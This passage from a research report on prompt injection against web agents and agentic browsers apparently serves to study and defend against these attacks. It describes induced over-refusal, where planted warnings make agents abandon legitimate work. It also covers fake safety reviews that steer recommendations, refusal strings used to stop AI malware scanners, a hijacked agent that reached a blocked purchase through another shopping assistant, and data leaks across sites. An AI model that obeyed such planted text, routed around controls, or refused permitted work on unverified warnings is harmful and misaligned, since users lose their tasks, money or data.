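An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has a reason to help the user. In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks on the guarded agent, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to check what else it had done.

AutoInject can deliberately search for attacks that let the agent complete the user's task, because its reward can include that task as well as the attacker's goal. GPT-5-nano completed 80.41% of tasks without an attack and 90.20% with AutoInject's text on the page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 75.00% to 98.52%. Chen and colleagues attribute these increases to the reward. The attacker's many attempts at each task probably helped too, since the search could favour texts that happened to coincide with a completed task. Completion during an attack can therefore exceed the benign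 rate without the agent being any safer. A different attacker might instead reward stopping, to prevent the agent from completing tasks.

The ASR over 64 attempts is also hard to compare with completion, because it counts tasks while completion usually counts single runs. An agent could complete a task safely in 63 attempts and obey the injection in the last, and the task would count as a success for the attacker. The rate per run is closer to the actual risk for someone buying one kettle. A single success matters more to a browser company whose users all read the same review, because the attacker can leave the working text in place.

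A tester could reconcile the two by taking the strongest injection found for each task, rerunning it several times from a fresh start, and sorting those runs into the five outcomes. The reruns would show what happens to users once the attacker has finished adapting, and which attacks had succeeded only by luck.

The attackers in these tests have advantages that someone posting a review lacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, a model examines how the agent behaved in each failed attempt, which outsiders can't do with another person's agent. But outsiders can test attacks on their own copy of the product or on a similar model. Chen and colleagues developed texts against GPT-5-nano and used them unchanged against other models doing banking tasks, with a single fixed attacker goal. The texts succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% to 7.9% of the time against three others, so developing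 an attack on the wrong model may achieve little.

The tests also reset everything after a failed attack, so stopping protects only that run. If B's 5% ASR applied independently to each attempt, an attacker with 64 attempts would succeed 96% of the time. But if the agent reported the review, the shop could delete it or the browser company could block the page, leaving the attacker with far fewer attempts. A test could measure this by letting reports carry over from one attempt to the next.

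### What a fair test of an abstaining agent reports

A fair test needs to report more than a pair of rates:

- **Outcomes.** Attacked runs appear under all five outcomes, with hidden hijacks separate from safe completions. Harm outside the attacker's goal, such as a payment for the wrong item, also gets its own count.
- **Clean copies.** The agent does the same tasks without the injection, so that readers can see false stops. *BrowseSafe++* has suitable material, because every attacked page comes with a clean copy and the same user task.
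- **Questions.** A simulated user answers them, with results for a user who always decides correctly and for one who approves everything. If the prompt forbids questions, the report says so.
- **Ability.** The results show how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal when its own user asks for it, and how often an injection diverts it without reaching that goal.
- **Attempts.** Success appears after one attempt, after several and after the full budget. The report states what the attacker could see, what the attacker was optimising for and whether a stop affected later attempts.
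- **Type of goal.** State-changing and answer-only goals have separate results, because a pause before an action can prevent only the first kind.
- **Uncertainty.** Rates come with the number of cases. Even a perfect score on WASP's 84 attacked tasks is compatible with a true ASR of about 3.5%.

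## Can an attacker make an agent stop legitimate work?

Stopping thwarted the attackers described so far because they wanted the agent to do something, but an attacker can also want the agent to stop. Suppose the attacker replaces the text about gift cards in the kettle's review with a false claim that the manufacturer has recalled this model and that nobody may order it until an investigation ends. A cautious agent that reads this declines the purchase and explains why, so the user doesn't get the kettle and the seller loses a sale.

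In induced over-abstention, an outsider can make an agent stop legitimate work by writing on a page the agent reads. Anything that makes an agent quicker to stop could make this attack easier. An attack success rate (ASR) that counts only harmful actions doesn't include these stops.

### Earlier attacks that caused refusals

Researchers first caused refusals in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods changed. An early attack, called jamming, added a strange string of characters to a document, and the attacker had to query the target repeatedly to find a string that worked. MutedRAG instead planted an order to explain bomb-making, so that the model would refuse to answer at all. On one set of questions, MutedRAG succeeded 74.8% of the time against the small model Llama 3 8B but only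 5.6% against GPT-5.2.

Li and colleagues' own attack, TabooRAG, contains no instructions. A model writes a document that places the subject of the question under an invented restriction, such as a court's protective order, and revises it until a test model refuses to answer. The attacker then plants the document in a system they have never queried. This can work because developers train different models to refuse on similar grounds. When an injection filter screened the documents, TabooRAG's success rate was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average for the best rival attack in each setting. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studies the same kind of refusal without a targeted attack, when the retrieved documents happen to include harmful text.

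Safety filters have the same weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found strings of about 30 characters that made Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter block over 97% of harmless requests. The attacker needed the filter's parameters and a way to alter the template of the user's prompts, far more access than a reviewer has.

### A false compliance hold

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested tool-using agents with a warning that needs no such access. The tasks came from AgentAbstain, which pairs each task where the agent should act with one where it should abstain. Xiao used the tasks where the agent should act and added a notice to something the agent would read, such as a document or a summary. The notice declared an urgent compliance hold that forbade publishing, sending or submitting the item. The unchanged official records still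 permitted the action.

Of 63 suitable pairs, 12 used tools with fixed fields that discarded the added text, which left 51. Each model ran once on each task with the original prompt and once with a prompt that put caution first:

| Model | Prompt | Clean tasks passed | Induced over-abstention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Original | 96% | 9.8% (4–21%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Caution first | 96% | 86.3% (74–93%) |
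| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Original | 98% | 21.6% (12–35%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Caution first | 90% | 64.7% (51–76%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 88% | 27.5% (17–41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Caution first | 71% | 41.2% (29–55%) |

Gemini's result is the most worrying. The model passed 96% of clean tasks with either prompt, so a developer who tested the cautious prompt only on clean tasks would have seen no sign of harm.

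The cautious prompt was extreme, however. It told the agent to look for any warning, hold or notice, and to stop and ask the user for confirmation if it found one. Agents that stopped were therefore following the developer's instructions, and a milder prompt might cause fewer stops. Many stops were probably deferrals, which a real user could have resolved by confirming that the item had clearance.

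In another respect, the test was easy for the agents, because the notice included a statement that it came from an unauthenticated outside inbox and that nobody had checked it. A real attacker would leave that out. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the notice as authoritative even though it pointed out that the file's own record listed the file as approved with no restrictions.

### What the rate counts

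A pair counts as induced over-abstention only if the agent passes the clean task and fails the same task with the warning, so an agent that failed every clean task would score zero. With the cautious prompt, GPT-5.4 passed 36 of the 51 clean tasks, so its over-abstention rate could not exceed 71%. It failed 21 of those 36 tasks (58%) when the warning was present. The equivalent figure for Gemini is 44 of 49 (90%).

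Some of these failures could be bad luck, since each condition had one run per task. If GPT-5.4 had a 71% chance of passing any task, with or without a warning, it would pass the clean run and fail the run with the warning in about 21% of pairs (0.71 × 0.29). Ordinary unreliability could therefore explain up to half of its 41.2%. The same calculation for Gemini gives 4%, so luck can't explain its 86.3%.

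GPT-5.4 also judged whether each agent's final message, including its own, was acceptable. Using one judge keeps the comparison consistent but doesn't remove the judge's biases. Xiao repeated part of the GPT-5.4 test three times, on 15 document-analysis tasks. With the false warning present, GPT-5.4 completed 64% of them with the original prompt and 31% with the cautious one, so the cautious prompt's effect was not due to chance in a single run.

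A smaller experiment used a real restriction, a litigation hold, and varied only how the file described it. DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks when the file gave a loud warning, and in none when it stated the facts of the hold in neutral language. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time for the warning and 48% for the neutral version, while Gemini stopped 43% and 14% of the time. If agents react to alarming words, an attacker can use such words to stop legitimate work, and agents may miss a real danger that is described calmly. But the warning also told the agents not to proceed, so they may have been obeying that instruction. In a separate set of seven publishing tasks, DeepSeek stopped equally often for both versions, and Gemini stopped slightly more often for the neutral one.

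### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao's remedy, Verify-Before-Abstain, combines labels with an instruction:

1. The software labels records with how far the agent should trust their source.
2. When a warning comes only from a low-trust source, the agent looks for support in an official record, a verification tool or the content itself.
3. If it finds support, it stops and reports the risk. Otherwise it continues, and may mention the warning.

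The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed despite the false warning.

| Tasks | Model | Original prompt | Caution first | Verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis (15) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Document analysis (15) | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Document analysis (15) | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing (16) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
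| Publishing (16) | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing (16) | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Agents completed many more tasks with verification than with the cautious prompt, but only slightly more than with the original prompt (71 of 93 versus 69, across all six rows). Since verification mostly undoes the damage of the cautious prompt, its value depends on whether it also makes agents handle real risks better.

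The evidence on whether verification makes agents leak more data is mixed. Xiao put confidential personal data in some files, with a low-trust note pointing it out, and counted how often out of seven agents disclosed it. In document analysis, DeepSeek's leaks went from zero to one with verification, and GPT-5.4 never leaked. In publishing, leaks went from three to two for DeepSeek, from two to three for GPT-5.4 and from four to one for Gemini. These samples are too small to show whether verification helped or hurt. Xiao also compared verification with the original prompt, so the results don't show whether it protects less well than the cautious prompt.

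Xiao supplied the trust labels, which real software would have to determine itself. Forging a label to make the warning appear verified made little difference in document analysis, because agents could still compare the warning with the approval record. In publishing, the forged label raised Gemini's abstention rate from 25% to 38%. When Xiao also altered the official records, agents stopped in 93% to 100% of the document-analysis tasks, which was correct given what the records showed.

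The remedy therefore needs a record that the attacker can't edit. A company's document system may have one. For the kettle, the agent could check an official list of recalls, as long as it finds the list itself rather than through a link in the review. But no official list would show whether a particular tour guide abandoned a customer.

### A rival seller's warning

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested claims of that kind in *Voluntary Servitude*. They planted reviews that accused established travel businesses of endangering customers and recommended a fictitious competitor, but gave the agent no instructions. In a comparison on four models, the agent recommended the competitor for 60.4% of requests, compared with 0.7% without planted reviews. When the reviews instead accused the businesses of unethical conduct, the rate was 8.2%, about the same as when they simply praised the competitor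 (6.8%). Most of the effect seems to have come from the models' tendency to prioritise safety.

Such reviews are also hard to filter. Two commercial detectors let through 100% and 78% of them, but only 54% and 16% of ordinary injections. Four fake reviews on a page of 120 worked almost as well as 32. On a live test page, Microsoft's Edge browser with Copilot chose the competitor in all 20 trials, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. Brave's assistant also chose it every time, but it did so with an ordinary injection too.

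This is worse for the kettle's seller than a stopped purchase because the rival gets the sale. The user's task still counts as complete, so a test might not record a problem.

Zendel and colleagues' defence requires independent support for a reported hazard instead of an official record. An added instruction tells the agent to treat a hazard as unverified if few sources mention it or if the accounts reporting it resemble one another. The agent may mention the hazard but can't reject a business because of it. Across three models and 450 answers, this reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. Agents still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of answers.

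The attacker in this test did not adapt. An attacker who knew the rule could report the same hazard from several accounts in different styles. The rule also delays genuine warnings, because the first customer to report a kettle fire is also a single source. When a shopping agent asks for approval to pay, it could instead tell the user that one reviewer says the kettle caught fire but the official list shows no recall. The user could then consider a lone false review briefly and still buy the kettle. But if attackers posted such reviews on every kettle, users would probably learn to ignore these notes.

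### Site owners who want agents to stop

A website's owner can use the same kind of text against agents sent to do harm. Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, present AutoGuard, which hides a message in a page's code where agents will read it but visitors won't see it. One model drafts messages, using failed drafts to guide the next attempt, and another checks whether a malicious agent refuses to continue after reading them. The system then tests the successful messages over 500 rounds, against several models and ten styles of malicious request, and keeps the one with the best average result.

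Lee and Park tested agents that collected personal data, wrote divisive comments on news articles or looked for security holes. On average, these agents achieved their goals in 78% of runs on unprotected pages and 9.1% on pages protected by AutoGuard. A plain legal warning reduced the rate only to 71.1%, so most of AutoGuard's effect came from its search for better wording. AutoGuard also stopped a version of Llama 3.3 altered to suppress refusals, which suggests that its messages work partly as ordinary injected commands and don't depend entirely on safety training.

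AutoGuard's defensive messages can stop legitimate agents as well as malicious ones. When Lee and Park added the messages to WebArena's everyday tasks, an agent using GPT-4o completed 4.4% of them, compared with a published baseline of 13.1%. An attacker trying to disrupt legitimate work would want this effect. Rewording the messages to spare legitimate agents removed the significant loss, but refusals by malicious agents fell by more than 10%. Lee and Park prefer the stronger wording and suggest using it only on sensitive pages, such as member directories.

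An attacker can also have another model remove suspicious text before the agent reads the page. This filtering restored the success rate to 79% for collecting personal data and 84% for divisive comments, though it tripled the time per page and raised the cost by about a third. Lee and Park respond by disguising the page's real email addresses as malicious code, so the filter deletes them. Data collection then succeeded in only 8% of runs. A hostile website could presumably use the same method to make an honest user's filter delete a competitor's price.

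Site owners have already used a simpler method, a fixed string that makes Claude refuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers the string so that they could test how their software handles refusals. The blogger Aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, describes adding it to every page of a personal site to reduce spam written by LLMs. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could write in a support ticket or a shared document could use the string too. If the software kept the string in a stored conversation, every later request failed until someone removed it. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026, but blocking one known string is much easier than blocking every plausible warning.

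### Who gains from a stopped agent

A seller can gain a customer by stopping an agent from buying from a rival. An extortionist could plant warnings that halt a company's agents and demand money to reveal where they are. The persistent refusals that Frichette describes would suit this scheme, although he reports no case of it. The warnings would have to be hard to find, because a company that knows which document is stopping its agents can delete it.

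People whose material is being inspected may gain most from stopping an agent. Olejnik points out that someone submitting a document or source code to an automated audit could include Anthropic's test string and end the run before any checks take place. Malware authors have tried similar tricks. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse and stop reading before it reached the harmful code. ESET doesn't report that this worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes North Korea-linked malware that contained 38 fake system messages about errors and expired credentials, also meant to make an AI tool stop its analysis.

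Attempts to make an agent stop legitimate work often fail. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI tools. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This rate doesn't cover refusals alone, because the text in some samples described them as harmless.

Stopping a security scanner is dangerous if the surrounding software treats a missing answer as a clean result. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET advises companies to run further checks when an LLM gives no answer, and never to rely solely on one LLM to decide whether code is safe.

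Other tasks do harm if they aren't finished in time, and Zhang, Xiong and Mao mention finance and healthcare. The earlier rule for when to act gave stopping a value of zero, which is roughly right for a kettle. Let *D* be the extra loss if the user's task goes undone, whether because the agent stopped or because an attacker hijacked it. The agent should then act when *p* is below (*B* + *D*)/(*B* + *D* + *L*). With the kettle's *B* and *L*, the limit is 1% when *D* = 0. It rises to 34% if the agent is ordering medicine and a missed order would cost the user an extra 50 dollars.

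An attacker who wants to do damage would choose tasks with a large *D*. An unverified warning is a poor reason to abandon such a task, but it may be a good reason to ask if someone can answer before the deadline.

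## What can abstention not prevent, and what do other defences add?

Abstention and deferral can only prevent an action that the agent hasn't yet taken, and only if a person or program can detect that the action is risky. Some injections do harm without any action, and others use actions that look harmless or finish before anyone has a reason to object.

### False answers and biased advice

Rules about payments do not apply to an agent's advice. Suppose the user asks only which kettle to buy, and an attacker has planted a review claiming that the 34-dollar one leaks. The agent recommends a more expensive kettle, and the user willingly buys it themselves because they believe the advice. Attacks of this kind were also the most successful against the most resistant agents in *BrowseSafe++*.

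An agent can repeat false information from a web page long after the user has closed it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that several mix information from different sites in their chat history. Near the end of the tests, they asked Perplexity's Comet which animals a fictional Alice likes, and it listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages. A phishing site could use this to plant a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent might identify the site as fake during the visit and still repeat the number weeks later, when it can no longer tell where the number came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't test this attack, but they did see ChatGPT in the Atlas browser mix up which page a fact came from. Because the attack needs no injected instruction, a detector that looks for instructions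 would miss it.

An attacker can also plant false records about the user. According to SC Media, the security company Zenity built a website that rapidly opened one address after another so that the browser's history showed visits to extreme pornography. An agent that summarised the history would report those visits as the user's own.

The bias can even come from the company that runs the chatbot. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) reports that WhatsApp hid instructions to its own chatbot in its help pages, directing it not to recommend privacy regulators. A user would have just as little reason to stop the agent here as in a prompt injection, although this case falls outside the definition used in this report because no outsider wrote the text.

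### Leaks that look like reading

In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading a page from another, even if both are open at once or one is embedded in the other. An agent can often read both pages. According to *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), agentic browsers keep a history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and replies at each step. Text from a bank's page and text from an attacker's page can therefore end up in the same context.

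In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack, the user visits a page that embeds another site in a frame and asks the agent for a summary. Text on the page tells the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter it into a form, which submits itself. The user asked the agent only to read, and nobody pressed a "send" button. The attack worked on Atlas in agent mode. It also worked in the other direction, so a malicious advertisement in a frame could steal from the page around it.

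In the kettle case, the review could include an instruction to check the warranty at a web address that ends in the user's postcode. Opening that address would send the postcode to whoever runs the site, even though the agent would seem to be only reading a page. A rule that holds only purchases and messages for approval would let the request through. Treating every new address as a way of sending data out would catch it, but the agent would then ask for approval much more often.

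Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that, even without an attacker, data leaves the user's control whenever the browser sends it to another company's server to run the model. That data can include more than the user sees on the screen. Atlas in agent mode and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome both read text in password fields that the page displayed as dots.

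### Damage done before anyone notices

If the agent still does what the user asked, the user may never think to stop it. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes an attack by Zenity in which a calendar invitation hijacked Perplexity's Comet when the user asked it to do a routine task. Without asking for approval, Comet read files on the user's computer, sent their contents to the attacker and returned the expected answer. Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before Zenity published the attack.

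Other attacks give the attacker access that outlasts the session. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in a simulated signed-in account. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting bills. A two-sentence note on the page claimed the export was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and told the reader to choose the "default positive option". A link led to a genuine consent screen, where the agent approved a stranger's access to the account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events from then on.

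The attack succeeded in all 73 runs without a defence. In 92 runs with a harmless note in place of the attack, the agent never made such a request. In one example, GPT-5.5 honestly told its user that it had approved the access and that the export could now proceed, but the report came too late to prevent the approval.

A shopper could suffer the same harm if the kettle's review claimed that delivery required approving a parcel-tracking service. Once the agent clicks "approve", the service can also read the shopper's later orders, and stopping the agent doesn't withdraw that access.

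### Routine steps that add up to a theft

When a control blocks a hijacked agent, the agent can try to get the same result another way. In an attack Zenity demonstrated on Atlas, the agent filled the victim's Amazon basket and switched the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's controls kept it from completing the purchase, so the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports that nobody had hacked Rufus, which responded to what looked like a customer's request.

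The control worked at the checkout button but covered only one way to place an order. Amazon could have enforced a rule on every order, because all orders pass through its servers. To do the same, the browser would have had to recognise that a chat message to a shopping assistant was also a purchase.

Asking the user for approval may not help if an earlier step has changed what they are approving. Suppose the review makes the agent "correct" the saved delivery address before it buys the kettle. The user sees a request to pay 34 dollars for the kettle they asked for. The item and price are right, so they approve it, and the kettle goes to the attacker. To catch the change, the request would have to show the delivery address, and the user would have to read it.

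### What happened to shipped browsers

Zenity presented these attacks at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* reports a total of over 20 flaws in the products of five companies.

| Product | What Zenity made it do | Obstacles in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas (OpenAI) | Send phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts; order goods through Rufus; make private GitHub projects public | Confirmation for sensitive actions; a block on the final purchase |
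| Comet (Perplexity) | Take over the computer; steal all the passwords in a 1Password account | No approval needed in the attack on local files |
| Claude extension (Anthropic) | Send phishing emails; add files to Google Drive; log in with one-time codes from the user's email | – |
| Edge with Copilot (Microsoft) | Open a site that ran malware in the background | – |
| Chrome with Gemini (Google) | Delete servers rented from Amazon | No success in tampering with local files; a malicious address had to arrive in pieces |

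Atlas had confirmation gates, but they did not prevent the attacks. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* lists these gates among the browser's boundaries and still calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the company has tested. SC Media's account of the talk doesn't mention whether the Claude extension or Edge asked for confirmation.

SC Media thought Chrome came out best, partly because Google was the only one of the five to patch every flaw Zenity reported. That doesn't contradict Zenity's view of Atlas, since a browser can have the most barriers and still be compromised by an attacker who bypasses them.

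These demonstrations show that attacks are possible but do not measure how often they would work. Zenity is a security company with an interest in the problem, and its researchers could keep trying until something succeeded. The Atlas results were also months old. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity disclosed them in January, and OpenAI says that it deployed an update earlier in the year and carried the protections over to the ChatGPT app. Zenity complains that each fix to Perplexity's Comet closed the exact route Zenity had disclosed but left the underlying behaviour unchanged.

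In a University of Washington study in January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined what each browser would allow if an injection succeeded. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read an embedded frame from another site. The other three browsers (Brave, Edge and Firefox) did not read any frames, and neither did Atlas outside agent mode.

The complete attack succeeded only against Atlas. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow instructions found on a page, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a simple injection and didn't look for better ones. Their basic test also favoured the attacker, because the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection.

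In this study, agents often thwarted the simple injections by asking the user for confirmation before acting. The researchers don't expect this to protect real users, because earlier research found that people overlook security warnings and tire of them. The study didn't test that expectation, because nobody in it had to decide whether to approve a request.

Some browsers were safer because their agents could do less. Firefox's chatbot can't act on websites, and it receives only the outer page's text, after the user clicks a button to summarise the page. The University of Washington notes that Firefox was the least risky browser and also had the most limited capabilities. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

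### Deciding what is allowed before reading the page

Another defence is to decide what the agent may do before it reads any untrusted data, instead of judging each action as it comes up. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone. An instruction hidden in a review that the agent reads later therefore can't add a gift card purchase to the plan.

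Holding an agent to a plan made in advance suits tools with clear functions, such as one that sends an email with a given recipient and subject. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, argue that it doesn't suit websites, where "click element 101" could buy a kettle, reply to a review or reset a password. The agent also has to see the page before it knows which element to click. If a shop unexpectedly asks the user to choose a colour, an agent held strictly to its original plan has no permitted next step. It would presumably have to stop, even though nobody has attacked it.

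Hossen moves the check to the website that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the website gets a list of what the user's task authorises, such as one client's access to one account. It rejects any request that isn't on the list. The agents still obeyed the injected note in all 70 attack runs with this check, but the website rejected every resulting request. It allowed the action in all 73 control runs in which the user had named it.

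A written instruction did much worse. When Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise a grant, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. Only 1 of 10 had succeeded with the same instruction on an earlier set of pages, which labelled the parties and used standard security vocabulary. A developer who tested only those earlier pages would have thought the instruction worked.

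The gate can also catch small mismatches. When the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to another, Haiku approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected each approval. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake.

Hossen's gate depends on the user being specific. When the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup, the list of allowed addresses was empty because the user had named none, so the gate would also have rejected a legitimate page's address. Hossen's successful control runs don't test this case, since the user named the address in all of them. Services would also have to accept such lists from agents and trust whoever writes them.

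*APEX* (2026) tries to allow more freedom by recording where each detail of an action may come from. For the kettle, its contract might permit one payment, for an item that the agent selects from the shop's search results, at a price under 40 dollars. It makes two checks before an action takes effect:

1. It traces the item, price and recipient back to sources that the contract permits. The gift card has no such source, so the software rejects it.
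2. It replaces some pieces of untrusted text with unique decoy tokens. If a decoy turns up in a proposed payment, the agent must have used text that the task gave it no reason to use.

After a rejection, the software first tries to repair the action. If that fails, it can hand the remaining work to a new agent that hasn't read the injection, and it ends the task only as a last resort. *APEX* reports an attack success rate of zero on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth. Its guarantee assumes that the contract captures what the user meant.

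It also excludes harm that falls within what the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to answer an email using the thread, and an attacker wrote part of that thread, the attacker can shape the answer without breaking the contract. Similarly, if a user asks for the best-reviewed kettle, an attacker who wrote some of the reviews can influence which kettle the agent picks.

### Hiding parts of the page and limiting clicks

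Villa and Tan built Prismata to work on existing websites without help from the sites' owners. It relies on browsers storing each page as a tree, in which every button sits inside a series of larger containers. The path from the top of the tree to a button rarely passes through text that an outsider wrote.

Each time the agent looks at a page, Prismata does the following:

1. For every button, link and form field, a model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model sees only the task, the element's own text and the containers around it. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.
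2. A model works down from the top of the tree and labels who wrote each part, seeing one more layer at a time. If it meets a container named "customer reviews", it labels everything inside as user content without reading it. Nothing inside can receive more trust than its container.
3. Another model, which sees only the task, decides which kinds of content the agent needs. Ordinary software removes the rest or makes it read-only, and rejects any click that the labels don't permit.

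If the user wants a kettle for under 40 dollars, Prismata can remove the reviews, so the agent never sees the gift-card line in them. If the user wants a well-reviewed kettle instead, the agent can read the reviews but can't click anything in them.

Villa and Tan tested it with pop-ups that tried to lure a GPT-5.4-mini agent to a malicious site. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content.

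| Type of pop-up | Attack success without / with Prismata | Tasks completed without / with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% / 26.6% |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% / 2.1% | 11.2% / 24.4% |
| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% / 0% | 2.3% / 24.8% |
| Says to ignore instructions | 100% / 0% | 0% / 19.9% |

With Prismata, average attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and the agent completed 23.0% of tasks under attack instead of 4.5%. Abstaining could also have reduced attack success, but it could not have increased task completion. Without attacks, Prismata lowered the agent's completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. It also raised model costs by about 47%, even with caching.

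There is less evidence on other attacks. Pop-ups are easier to remove than reviews because few tasks need them, while a shopper may need the reviews. Attacks from WASP succeeded once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Attacks that adapted to Prismata also failed, but each type was tested on only about 20 tasks, so its true success rate could be as high as 14%. Prismata handles only text, so it doesn't protect against instructions in images.

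Hiding content can also block a legitimate task, much as a false stop does, for example when Prismata disables a button that the task needs. On 20 pages labelled by an expert, the strictest model excluded about 17% of the elements the expert allowed, and 1.3% of the elements it allowed were ones the expert excluded. The agent can't explain such a failure to its user, because the button is hidden from it.

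Villa and Tan leave it to the websites' moderators to deal with fake reviews that merely promote a product. The gift card could also be a harder case than it looks, because a model that sees only "Add to cart" and the containers around it may not be able to tell a gift card's button from a kettle's. A request for approval that shows the full basket would let the user see which item was added.

### How much a second layer adds

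Any two defences, like an agent and its guard, protect best when they fail on different attacks. The share of attacks that gets past both is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate *on the attacks that the first one missed*. If each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, the result can be anywhere from 1% (10% × 10%) to 10%, depending on how far the misses overlap:

| Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that get past both | Chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts |
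|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% | 96% |
| 100% | 10% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes the same chance on each attempt. An attacker who learns from failures would do better.

Villa and Tan measured how often two of Prismata's layers could fail together, instead of assuming that their failures were independent. They collected 90,408 examples of third-party content from real web pages. In 1.2% of them, the content lay on the path to something an agent could click, where it might mislead the first model. In 8.7% of those cases, the second model had no warning from an earlier container or heading. Both conditions held in 0.10% of all the examples, most of which were ordinary links. These percentages describe how people build web pages, not how often attacks succeed, and they depend on language models having sorted the examples correctly.

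In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without the automatic reviewer and 5.83% with it. This suggests that roughly 31% of the attacks that fooled the agent also got past the reviewer.

Layers of defence can depend on each other in less obvious ways. The browser's same-origin policy normally protects a bank's page even if the user visits a malicious site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that when an agent can read both, this protection is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. An injection that succeeds against the agent can therefore also get around the same-origin policy.

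A second defence is most useful when it works on different information from the first. The same wording might fool another model that reads the same review. Hossen's gate compares a request with a list and never reads the review, so better wording can't get past it. According to SC Media, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury also wants developers to rely on hard boundaries in code, because he considers written guardrails mostly useless.

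### Living with a problem that may never go away

Fox News reports that OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be eliminated and compares it to scams and social engineering. The company also acknowledges that agent mode gives attackers more opportunities. Its strategy is to keep testing, patch quickly and use several layers of defence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

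If some attacks will always succeed, it makes sense to limit what a hijacked agent can reach. Fox News advises people not to connect an AI browser to their main email account, cloud storage or payment methods without a clear reason. A shopper could give the agent a prepaid card with 40 dollars on it, which would cover the kettle but not the 99-dollar gift card. The larger payment would fail even if the agent, the guard and the user had all accepted it.
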